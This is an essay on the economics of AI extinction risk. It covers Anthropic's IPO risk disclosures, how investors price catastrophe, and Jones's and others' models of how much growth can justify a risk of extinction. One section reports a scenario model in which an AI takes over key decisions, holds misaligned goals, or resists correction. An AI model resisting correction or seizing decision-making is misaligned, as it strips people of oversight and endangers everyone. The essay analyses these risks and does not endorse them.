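
### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed for an IPO on 26 October 2026. US law requires companies to tell buyers about the risks, and Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the section is 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's, and calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes in an IPO filing.

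ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's central sentence, which reports concerns raised "both within our organization" and by outsiders that sufficiently advanced AI could, without proper safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The sentence gives no probability or date, so it can't be used to calculate h. Amodei, the chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, also without a date, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

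Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays the danger down to sound like a normal company. The page counts are consistent with this, since most of the 93 pages concern staff, regulation, computing power, lawsuits and other risks that any large technology company might list.

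For valuation, the more useful passages are about losses that stop short of extinction:

- A serious accident with any company's frontier AI could bring public anger and sweeping regulation, and so hurt Anthropic even if its own models had done nothing wrong. Ortutay quotes this passage. It describes a yearly probability p and a fraction b for the whole industry, which a shareholder can't avoid by owning several AI companies.
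- The insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reports. More of the loss would then fall on shareholders, which raises b.
- Anthropic has made about $750 billion of computing commitments, by Mills' account, while its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. This is an ordinary failure risk. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, notes a bond rating of BB+, just below investment grade, but also $114 billion in cash.

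*AI's exciting investment opportunity* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the filing's pages on risk: "These risks will increase as AI systems substantially automate AI research and development." According to Mowshowitz, this automation is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. An analyst who takes both statements at face value has to put the highest growth and the highest hazard in the same scenario.

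Buyers also get limited control over the balance between growth and safety. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board, and a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. If Anthropic gave up some growth for the sake of safety, outside shareholders would not have the votes to stop it. They would not necessarily be worse off, since lowering the hazard by a tenth of a point would offset a tenth of a point less growth.

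Despite the warnings, Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the expected range, for a total value of $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), although US share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows.

Buyers may still have allowed for some risk of extinction. Someone who thought the shares were worth $91 before considering that risk could take off 9% and still pay $83. A first-day rise of 17% is also ordinary, since the average for IPOs is about 19%.

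### Can investors ignore futures in which nobody collects?

That average comes from *Some quick thoughts on Anthropic, mega IPOs, and ‘existential risks to humanity’* (Ro, 2026), which also gives the usual argument for leaving extinction out. The argument is that the risk alone is no reason to sell, because money will matter little to anyone if a catastrophe comes, and investors who sold their shares out of fear will have missed the returns if it doesn't.

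As advice on which assets to own, this is largely right. An investor who sells shares has to hold something else, and cash and bonds are just as useless when nobody is left. Suppose that other assets of similar risk return 8% a year for as long as humanity survives. An investor who put 20 into them could draw the same payments as the standard claim makes, in the same futures. The claim is therefore worth 20 of those assets whatever the hazard h, because h lowers the value of both equally. An investor who applied h only to the claim would judge it overpriced and sell it to buy assets exposed to the same hazard.

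But the argument fails if an investor sells in order to spend the money, because extinction next year doesn't take away a holiday enjoyed this year. Discounted at 8%, a payment of 100 due in ten years is worth 45 today if survival is certain, and 40 if there is a 10% chance that nobody will be there to receive it. Ro is right that a payment has no value in a future without people (asset-pricing theory gives it a weight of zero there), but leaving that future out amounts to treating survival as certain when its probability is 90%. People who require 8% when survival is certain, and who believe in the 10% risk, should value the standard claim at 18.4 in terms of today's spending. If it sells for 20, they should save somewhat less. The adjustment is modest at Hubinger's minimum, but at Williams's 40% a year there would be little point in saving for old age.

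Shareholders can also lose money from extinction risk before any extinction occurs. Few plan to hold their shares forever, and the price they get when they sell depends on what buyers believe at the time. If buyers who had never thought about extinction came to expect a 10% chance of it within ten years, and still required an 8% return on top of compensation for that risk, the value of the standard claim would fall from 20 to 18.4. Cash would lose nothing, so an investor who expects beliefs to change this way has a reason to sell first.

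The argument is weakest for catastrophes that leave many survivors, because the survivors would still want their money. The Metaculus forecasters consider such catastrophes more likely than near-extinction.

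## How much extinction risk faster growth can justify

A share can keep its price when extinction risk rises if growth rises by the same amount, but that calculation counts only the owner's lost payments. The Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated how much growth would compensate people for the danger to their lives as well as their incomes. His 2023 working paper was published in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024).

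### When to switch AI off

Suppose that advanced AI makes consumption grow at a rate g, with a hazard h of extinction for as long as it runs. Society chooses the number of years T to run it. Consumption per person rises from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−hT). To keep the problem simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. People take the gamble today, and if they survive they consume c for ever. With N people and time preference ρ, expected welfare is

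e^(−hT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

N and ρ multiply everything, so they have no effect on the best T. Running AI slightly longer adds utility at the rate g × u′(c)c, where u′(c) is the value of an extra unit of consumption. It also costs h × u(c), because everyone who dies loses the whole utility of being alive. It pays to continue as long as

g/h > v(c), where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)c).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, Jones's figure of $10 million per life comes to $250,000 a year. Average consumption is around $40,000, so v is about 6.

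People value a year of life more highly, relative to their consumption, as they get richer. With the constant that Jones adds to utility, written ū,

v(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1, and v(c) = ūc^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1) otherwise.

If today's consumption is 1, then v = 6 requires a ū of 6 for log utility, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3. Society should run AI until v has risen from 6 to g/h. The table shows the results for g = 10% and h = 1%, so that g/h = 10. (Jones reports the rows for γ = 1, 2 and 3, and the row for 1.5 comes from the same formula.)

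| Risk aversion | Years of AI | Consumption multiple | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| γ = 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.25 | 8% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With log utility, log c has to rise by 4 for v to reach 10, which means consumption must grow to about 55 times its starting level (e⁴ ≈ 55). With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, so a 57% rise in consumption is enough.

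At h = 2%, g/h is 5, which is less than 6, so nobody should start, whatever their γ. The cutoff is a hazard of 1.67% a year. Jones made up both hazards for illustration, but real opinions fall on both sides of the cutoff. Hubinger's minimum is 1.05%, and Williams's figure is 40%.

The one-in-three gamble raises expected utility only from 6 to 6.7, despite the 55-fold gain. Utility rises from 6 to 10, but people have only a 67% chance of surviving to enjoy it. If people with γ = 2 ran AI for the same 40 years, their expected utility would fall from 6 to 4.7.

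### The part of life that cash flows omit

The cash-flow calculation implicitly sets v = 1, the value Jones's formula gives if utility is proportional to consumption. At 10% growth, the break-even hazard is then 10% a year instead of 1.67%. Because v stays at 1 however rich people become, a society that maximised expected consumption would never switch off an AI with a 1% hazard. Its expected consumption would grow by 9% a year forever, even though the chance that anyone was still alive would fall to 1% after 460 years.

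A year of life is worth six years of consumption. One of those six is the consumption itself, and the other five are the value people get from being alive beyond what they spend, which company dividends do not include.

In a cash-flow valuation, a permanent 11% rise in payments would offset a one-off 10% chance of extinction. With log utility, consumption would have to rise by 95%, because 0.9 × (6 + log 1.95) ≈ 6, where 6 is the utility of current consumption and extinction counts as zero. With γ = 2, consumption would have to triple. With γ = 3, no increase would be enough, because utility can never exceed 6.5, and 0.9 × 6.5 is 5.85, which is less than 6.

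### What infinite consumption is worth

Economists call utility "bounded" when it has such a ceiling. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, so it is 6 today (c = 1) and cannot exceed 7. Even unlimited growth would add only a sixth to the current value of life. People whose consumption would otherwise stay at today's level should therefore accept at most a 14% risk of extinction (1 − 6/7) in return for infinite consumption tomorrow.

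Jones's second model gives lower limits, because it allows for the growth that people would have had anyway. A society chooses between ordinary growth of g₀ = 2% for ever and an AI that brings faster growth after a single, immediate chance of killing everyone. Jones calculates the highest chance, P*, that is worth taking. For an AI that brings infinite consumption at once, known as a singularity,

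P* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)g₀/(ρ − b + m)),

where b is the birth rate and m the death rate. Jones sets ρ − b at 1% and m at 1%. With γ = 2, the first factor is 1/7 and the second is 1/2, so the limit is 7.1%. The second factor is there because ordinary growth also brings people closer to the ceiling, and in this case it would eventually deliver half of the discounted gain with no risk.

| Highest acceptable chance of extinction | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
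|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

The limit of 4.9% for γ = 2 is very close to the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. With near-log utility, even their mean estimate of about 16% would be acceptable. With γ = 1.5, the limit for 10% growth is about 10%.

With γ of 1 or less, people should accept any risk short of certain death for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and sees it as a reason to prefer γ above 1. But a fixed ceiling on utility is questionable too. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, relays the economist Philip Trammell's point that unlimited wealth buys a better life now than it did a thousand years ago because people have since invented new medicines and other goods. If AI raised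 the ceiling from 7 to 8 in the same way, the acceptable risk in the simple example would rise from 14% to 25%.

### Longer lives

The last two columns of the table assume that AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, this raises the acceptable extinction risk from 4.9% to 29%. The increase is large because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and because lower mortality is, in Jones's phrase, "in the same units" as extinction risk.

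Discounting explains the size of the effect. Future utility counts for less partly because people may die before they enjoy it, so a lower death rate reduces the discount rate on utility from 2% to 1.5%. A constant stream of utility is then worth 1/0.015 = 67 instead of 1/0.02 = 50. Even without extra growth, people could accept a 25% chance of losing all of it and be as well off as before.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this argument much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only people alive now, who have an average of 40 years left. If a superintelligent AI could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left on average. Launching it would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is roughly 40. If AI added only 20 years, the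 break-even risk would be 33%.

These figures count a year in the distant future as much as next year. With a time preference of 3% a year, the 40 years are worth 1/(1/40 + 0.03) = 18 and the 1,400 years are worth 1/(1/1400 + 0.03) = 33, so the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%. Bostrom also allows for people valuing each additional year less, and for AI becoming safer while they wait. Both make a short delay more attractive, though many of the acceptable risks remain high. Critics on the forum LessWrong object that the sum of life-years in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* leaves out people's wish for their children and the world to continue.

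### Births and future generations

The mortality results depend on what happens to births. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster forever, and welfare counts every additional person. The welfare formula includes only the difference between births and deaths, so if births fell by as much as deaths, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 would return to 4.9%, even though everyone would live twice as long.

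Jones answers part of this objection with a different example, in which a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the population without making it grow forever. Someone who adds up everyone's utility without discounting would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction in exchange for that doubling, but this reasoning still treats a larger population as a gain.

*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, by the forum writer harsimony (2024), tests several ways of valuing population, assuming that AI brings a singularity and raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable extinction risk is 52% if welfare is proportional to population, compared with 30% in Jones's version. It is 36% if welfare depends on the logarithm of population, and 8% if the value of extra people falls faster still. The 36% figure is doubtful because harsimony sets today's population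 to 1, whose logarithm is zero. The people alive today therefore add nothing to initial welfare, so there is less to lose from extinction. The choice of units would be harmless in most economic models, but here it changes the comparison with extinction, which is valued at zero.

There is also reason to doubt that extinction and ordinary death can be measured in the same units. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows that a purely selfish person, who cares only about the total chance of dying, discounts the future by m + h, where m is the ordinary death rate and h is the extinction hazard. A family line can replace its dead through births, so its discount rate is m + h − b, where b is the birth rate. If births match deaths, only h is left. People who care about their descendants as much as themselves should therefore be far less willing to accept extinction risk in exchange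 for lower mortality. In Jones's model, the death of a tenth of the population is as bad as a 10% chance of extinction, but Jones acknowledges that many people feel otherwise, which could lower the acceptable risks.

Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones does this by reducing ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%. With infinite consumption and no change in mortality, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. It would fall to zero without discounting, because a finite gain cannot justify risking an endless future. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change in ρ − b raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The discount rate on utility is then 0.05% with AI and 0.55% without it, which makes the future with AI about eleven times as valuable. Almost all of that difference comes from faster population growth, since deaths fall while births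 stay fixed.

### Aligned and misaligned AI

In Jones's second model, all the extinction risk falls on the day society adopts AI. In Growiec and Prettner (2026), *The Economics of p(doom)*, extinction may also come decades later. The risk depends on whether an AI that can do all valuable work arrives, whether it takes over the main decisions, whether its goals are misaligned (in conflict with human flourishing) from the start, and, if they are not, whether it resists correction when circumstances change. If each of the four has a 50% chance, the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is (½)³ + (½)⁴ ≈ 19%.

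In the good case, an aligned and correctable AI maximises human welfare for ever. In the bad cases, the AI may devote all resources to something people have no use for. It may also optimise for a definition of consumption that leaves out a necessity, such as fresh water, or includes something deadly, such as a new addictive drug. Fast growth may have side effects that build up until they are lethal, or the AI may stop working after people come to depend on it.

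*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes work of this kind, including Jones's, for assuming that a misaligned AI will harm people and not examining what incentives it would have to help or harm them. If people were useful to the AI, h would be lower than the chance of misalignment.

Growiec and Prettner compare AI that brings growth of up to 40% a year with a world that has no AI takeover and grows at 1.75% a year. The first two columns of figures below show their results for 30% growth and a 3% rate of time preference. The last column shows the same calculation for γ = 1.5 with Jones's value of life.

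| | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 1.5, with a year of life worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | 45% | 0.28% | 16% |
| Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction | 42 years | 196 years | 63 years |
| Highest acceptable chance of extinction after 50 years | any | 1.2% | 68% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer γ = 1.5 and conclude that society should hardly ever build such an AI unless it is almost completely safe. Their table and discussion put the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction at 0.28%, though one sentence of the paper gives 0.0028%. The limit is so low mainly because they value life so highly. They set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results fit a starting level about 47,000 times as high. If the starting level is average US consumption of $40,000 a year, subsistence is less than a dollar a year. A year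 of life is worth about 11 years' consumption with γ = 1, 430 with γ = 1.5 and 47,000 with γ = 2. At $40,000 a year, the γ = 1.5 value is $17 million per year of life, compared with Jones's $250,000.

Setting the value of a year of life to 6 raises the acceptable chance of immediate extinction from 0.28% to 16%. This is still far below the chance of catastrophe that some researchers expect, so the result still supports caution but no longer justifies a near-ban. With log utility, the same change raises the limit only from 45% to 59%.

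The timing of the danger matters as well. With log utility, people would accept certain extinction after 42 years because they would enjoy four decades of 30% growth first, and discounting shrinks whatever comes later. They therefore accept any chance of extinction after 50 years. If the hazard instead rises as consumption grows, much of the benefit disappears. For a hazard that levels off at a maximum, Growiec and Prettner find that the maximum must be below 1.7% a year with log utility and below 0.009% with γ = 1.5. (The second figure again depends on the high value of life.)

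They also calculate how much people would give up for safety if AI development could not be stopped. With log utility, 30% growth and a 10% chance of immediate extinction, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove the risk. Consumption that grows at 30% a year increases eightfold in seven years, so giving up seven-eighths of it amounts to reaching every future standard of living seven years late. With a year of life worth 6, the share would still be 80%.

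The effect of patience on the acceptable risk depends on γ. With log utility, the acceptable chance of immediate extinction rises from 34% at a time preference of 5% to 88% at 0.2%, because fast growth adds utility without limit and a patient society gives more weight to the later gains. With γ = 2, the acceptable chance falls by more than four-fifths over the same range, because utility has a ceiling that ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to, and patient people mind the wait less.

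### Growth without AI, and pauses

In Jones's first model, society runs AI for 40 years and then switches it off, at which point consumption stops growing. Houlden lets consumption grow at 2% a year without AI and spreads the extinction risk over the years in which AI runs. Before the 2% growth is added, Houlden's version runs AI for 37 years instead of 40 because it uses γ = 1.01 instead of 1. Adding the growth reduces the 37 years to 15 and the total risk of extinction from 31% to 14%.

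For log utility, the condition for continuing becomes

(g − g₀)/h > v(c) + g₀/ρ.

Only the growth that AI adds now counts as a benefit, so with h = 1% the left side is 8 instead of 10. Extinction now also destroys the growth that people would have had without AI, which adds 0.4 to the right side when ρ = 5%. Log c can therefore rise by 8 − 6 − 0.4 = 1.6, which takes 16 years at 10% growth, close to Houlden's figure. In some of Houlden's other cases, ordinary growth removes the reason to start at all. Ordinary growth makes little difference when AI growth is very fast, because 2% a year is then a poor substitute.

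Houlden also asks whether society should wait for AI to become safer. Suppose AI would bring 30% growth, and a six-month pause would reduce its hazard from 1% a year to 0.95% or 0.9%. The effect on discounted welfare ranges from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%. The pause helps only if γ is low and either society is patient or the pause achieves the larger reduction. With higher γ, the small cut in risk does not make up for the delay in growth.

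When society can choose how long to pause, the published results favour a long pause in a few cases and no pause in the others. In one case the best pause is five years, which cuts the hazard from 1% to 0.6%. But in August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind these results. The code had found local optima, which are pause lengths that beat similar lengths but may be worse than very different ones. Corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original table missed. Houlden left the table unchanged, so a pause length of zero in it is not evidence against pausing.

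### Whose lives and whose decision

All these models set the utility of death to zero. That choice is harmless, because only the gap between life and death matters, and the value of a year of life determines that gap. But the estimate of 6 for that value comes from small risks to individuals, such as those in dangerous jobs. Jones applies it to the loss of everyone at once, with no extra penalty for the end of human history. Someone who thinks extinction is twice as bad as the loss of the lives alone would use 12 instead. At 10% growth, a hazard of 1% a year would then be too high to justify starting, even with log utility.

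The choice of γ is harder to settle because it represents three attitudes at once: how people feel about gambles over income, how readily they move consumption from one year to another, and how much growth they would want in return for a risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner point out that these attitudes may differ. The survey questions about new jobs measured only the first.

The value of a year of life also varies between people. With γ = 2, an American with half the average consumption has a v of 2.5 and should accept a hazard of up to 4% a year for 10% growth. At twice the average, v is 13 and the limit is 0.8%. With log utility, the two limits are closer, at 1.9% and 1.5%. Bostrom likewise expects the old, the sick and the poor to prefer an earlier launch. But the formula breaks down for very poor people. At a quarter of average US consumption and γ = 2, it values a year of life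 at 0.75 years' consumption, which is less than the value of that year's consumption alone, even though a person must be alive to enjoy it.

Poorer people should take the larger risk only if they share in the growth. Jones assumes that everyone's consumption rises at the same rate. If AI gave its owners 10% growth and everyone else 2%, then at h = 1% the ratio g/h would be 10 for the owners and 2 for everyone else, which is below their limit of 6. The owners would want to continue and everyone else would want to stop, although all would face the same chance of dying.

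Jones's calculations assume a single planner who weighs everyone's welfare, and no such planner exists. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) suggests that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse. Jones also says that AI labs do not take into account the risk to everyone else, which is one reason society may be spending too little on safety. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to decide whether to take the risk, and think that competition may push them to gamble even if they would rather not.

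Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that a risk of a few per cent can be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take larger risks. Spreading a new safety method could therefore increase the chance of extinction if it makes AI just safe enough for such people to launch it when they would otherwise have held back.

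## Risk that depends on safety spending and speed

In most of the calculations so far, the hazard h is a fixed number, and people decide only whether to accept it. But governments and AI companies can also spend money to reduce the hazard, and they can develop AI faster or slower.

### What a lower risk is worth

At the $10 million or so per life that US agencies use when they write safety rules, the average American should pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a year, or a little over 5% of GDP. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from this calculation and compares it with COVID-19, when Americans gave up almost 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. (Jones doesn't argue that 4% was the right amount.)

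The $100,000 is a fair price only for removing the whole risk, so Jones's model allows for spending that works less well. A single danger of extinction lies T years ahead. Until then, people spend a share s of their income on reducing its probability P. They should raise s until the last dollar of safety is worth as much to them as the last dollar of consumption, which means

s / (1 − s) = η × P × V.

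Here η is the percentage by which P falls when safety spending rises by 1%, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. If that value is $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year, V is about 180. If P is 1% and η is as low as 0.01, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%, so people should spend almost 2% of GDP on safety.

In practice η changes with the amount spent. Jones assumes that

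P = P₀ × [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^(sT)],

where P₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, and ξ is how much of that removable part would disappear if society spent one full year's GDP. The main case has P₀ = 1%, φ = ½, ξ = ½ and T = 10, and the best share is then 15.8% of GDP. Ten years at that rate add up to 1.58 years' GDP, which removes 1 − 0.5^1.58 = 67% of the removable half and leaves a risk of 0.67%.

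| Case | Best share of GDP | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| P₀ = 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| P₀ = 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

For a 10% risk within ten years, the lower limit of Hubinger's estimate, the same formula gives safety spending of almost 40% of GDP. A risk of 5.3% would still remain, because spending can eliminate at most half of the risk.

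### When the right amount is zero

The first dollar spent on safety has to save more than a dollar's worth of expected life. In Jones's model this requires, approximately,

ξ × T × φ × P₀ × V > 1.

V is now about 120 instead of 180, since people will be ten years older when the danger comes and they discount the future a little. In the main case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 120 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If φ or ξ were five times smaller, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. It would also be zero if P₀ were 0.1%. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12%, should therefore spend nothing unless they think safety work is far more effective than Jones assumes.

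Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones repeats the calculation 10 million times with random values. He draws P₀ uniformly between 0 and 2%, φ between 0 and 1, ξ between 0 and 0.99, the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million, and T between 5 and 20 years. The best level of safety spending averages 8.1% of GDP across the runs. Spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in 65.1% of runs, and spending nothing is best in 33.1%. If P₀ can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7%, but spending nothing is still best in 12.8% of runs.

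Optimal safety spending falls between zero and 1% of GDP in fewer than 2% of the runs with the original ranges. In this model, if safety spending is worthwhile at all, a society should nearly always spend a lot on it. The averages are less reliable because they depend on the ranges Jones chose. A maximum risk of 2% is low compared with the estimates in most expert surveys. A uniform distribution for ξ implies that spending a year's GDP would on average remove about half of the removable risk, and there is no evidence for that.

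### Other catastrophes change the price

Jones considers only AI risk and would account for other extinction risks by discounting the future slightly more. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that a society facing several catastrophes can make mistakes if it judges each one separately.

Suppose that two disasters each have a 1% chance per year of halving consumption for good. If γ = 2 and growth g and time preference ρ are both 2%, expected utility is

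−1 / [c × (ρ + g − p₁ − p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the yearly probabilities. The term in round brackets is 2% with both disasters, 3% with one and 4% with neither. People would therefore give up a third of their consumption for ever to remove one disaster while the other remains, but only a quarter to remove the second once the first is gone. An unsolved disaster threatens to leave them poor, and poor people suffer more from a further loss.

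If preventing each of two disasters costs 30% of consumption, either project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. Doing both would cost 51% of consumption (since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) but be worth only 50%, which is slightly worse than doing neither. The best policy is therefore to prevent only one.

Extinction risks work the other way round, because removing one makes it more valuable to remove another. A steady stream of 1 unit of utility a year is worth 1/(ρ + h₁ + h₂). With a discount rate ρ of 2% and two extinction hazards, h₁ and h₂, of 1% each, that is 25. Removing one hazard raises the value to 33 and removing both raises it to 50, so the second removal is worth twice as much as the first. The first is worth less because the remaining hazard can still end the stream. Reducing the risk of nuclear war or engineered pandemics would therefore strengthen the case for spending on AI safety,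 as long as those dangers threaten extinction and not a disaster that people survive.

### Waiting to learn

Lashkari, a New York Fed economist, objects in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (conference slides misdated to 2023) that most proposals for making AI safer also affect how fast companies develop it, so society may be unable to choose safety spending and speed separately. Lashkari also points out that people learn about the danger as they go, whereas Jones's model has a single decision.

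Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model this kind of learning. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. If the new technology turns out to have a disastrous flaw, some sectors will be unable to switch back. The probability m that such a flaw exists falls with each year that passes without a disaster. In their numerical example, m starts at 20%, and a flaw, if there is one, comes to light at a rate of 5% a year. After 20 years without a disaster, m is 8%, and after 40 it is 3%.

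Half of the sectors using the new technology when disaster strikes would be stuck with it. Write O and N for a sector's output with the old and new technology, and d for the yearly damage after a disaster as a multiple of N. A sector should switch when

N − O > m × 5% × ½ × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is this year's gain from switching. The right side is the chance of disaster this year, times the chance of being stuck, times the loss. Both terms in the square brackets are constant-growth valuations, with ρ = 4% as the discount rate and g_O and g_N as the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

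The old technology grows at 2%, and damages range from one to five times output. If the new technology grows at 2.6%, then under the formula the least harmful sectors should switch after about 18 years and the most harmful after about 43. If it grows at 3.8%, the first sectors should switch sooner, after 9 years, but the last should switch later, after 59. Faster growth makes the new technology attractive earlier but also makes the potential damage grow faster, since a more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong. When g_N is close to ρ, most of the benefit lies so far in the future that a delay of a few decades loses little of it.

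This result applies only to large harms. If damages are smaller than the new technology's output, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth should speed up adoption. They also assume that society learns about the flaw at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, they learn less by waiting, and a trial in a few sectors may be better. The disasters they consider include disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks, and they measure damages in units of output with no risk aversion, so the example is of little use for assessing extinction risk.

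### Danger per year and danger per step

Whether slower development makes AI safer depends on where the danger comes from. State hazard comes from having AI of a given capability in use, so it accumulates with every year at that level. Step hazard comes from moving to a more capable system whose behaviour nobody has seen, and it accumulates with each advance, however long the advance takes.

Suppose AI has to advance ten steps before it becomes safe. Each step adds 0.01 to the total hazard, and each year on the way adds 0.02. As before, a total hazard of H means the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

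| Pace | Hazard from years | Hazard from steps | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.10 | 0.10 | 18% |
| 10 years | 0.20 | 0.10 | 26% |
| 10 years, and safety research halves both hazards | 0.10 | 0.05 | 14% |
| 10 years, and unhurried steps are half as dangerous | 0.20 | 0.05 | 22% |
| 2.5 years, and rushed steps are twice as dangerous | 0.05 | 0.20 | 22% |

Slowing down by itself doubles the state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged. Slowing down helps only if people use the extra time to make AI safer, or if haste makes each step more dangerous. In this example, safety research has to cut both hazards by a third for the slower schedule to be no riskier than the faster one.

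Unlike slowing down, stopping for good avoids the remaining steps. But if people stopped after five steps and kept using the AI they had, within another five years the total hazard would exceed that of the five-year schedule.

### Can faster growth be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use state hazard to argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that humanity ever destroys itself. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed. If progress does eventually make the world safe, faster progress lowers the total risk because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level.

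Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why the world might become safer. As in Jones's models, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, so they will give up more consumption for safety. On the best path in the model, the hazard is proportional to c^(1−γ)/V, where V is the value of humanity's future. If γ is above 1, V levels off while c keeps growing, so the hazard falls. With γ = 1.5, a fourfold rise in consumption halves the hazard once V has levelled off. The hazard first rises, while people are too poor to care much about safety, and then declines. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern proposed for pollution. With γ of 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly or not at all, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

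(In Martin and Pindyck's model wealth has no such effect. Each disaster there takes a fixed fraction of consumption, so rich and poor people would give up the same share of income to avoid it.)

In an illustration with γ = 1.5, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and rises for another 25 years or so before declining. Humanity has a 65% chance of surviving for good. A ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. It would also raise the risk over the following ten years from 1.1% to 1.3%, because the more dangerous years would come sooner. An investor who cares mostly about the next decade's payments would therefore lose from the acceleration, even though it improves the odds of long-term survival.

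The argument also requires all technologies to speed up together. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a year, rises in proportion to AI capability and falls with (1 + t)² as laws and safety measures improve at their own pace. If capability grows like the square root of 1 + t, the risk over all future time is 2%. But if it grows in proportion to 1 + t, the hazard falls only as 1/(1 + t), and catastrophe becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a similar example. It is probably closer to the AI debate than their main model, since people who want to slow AI seldom want to slow vaccines or safety research too.

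The results are less clear for step hazard. Jones's trade-off between AI growth and extinction involves step hazard, because each doubling of consumption carries the same risk at any speed. Total risk therefore depends only on the stopping point, not on speed. If taking a step faster makes it more than proportionally riskier, speeding up raises total risk unless safety policy responds strongly enough.

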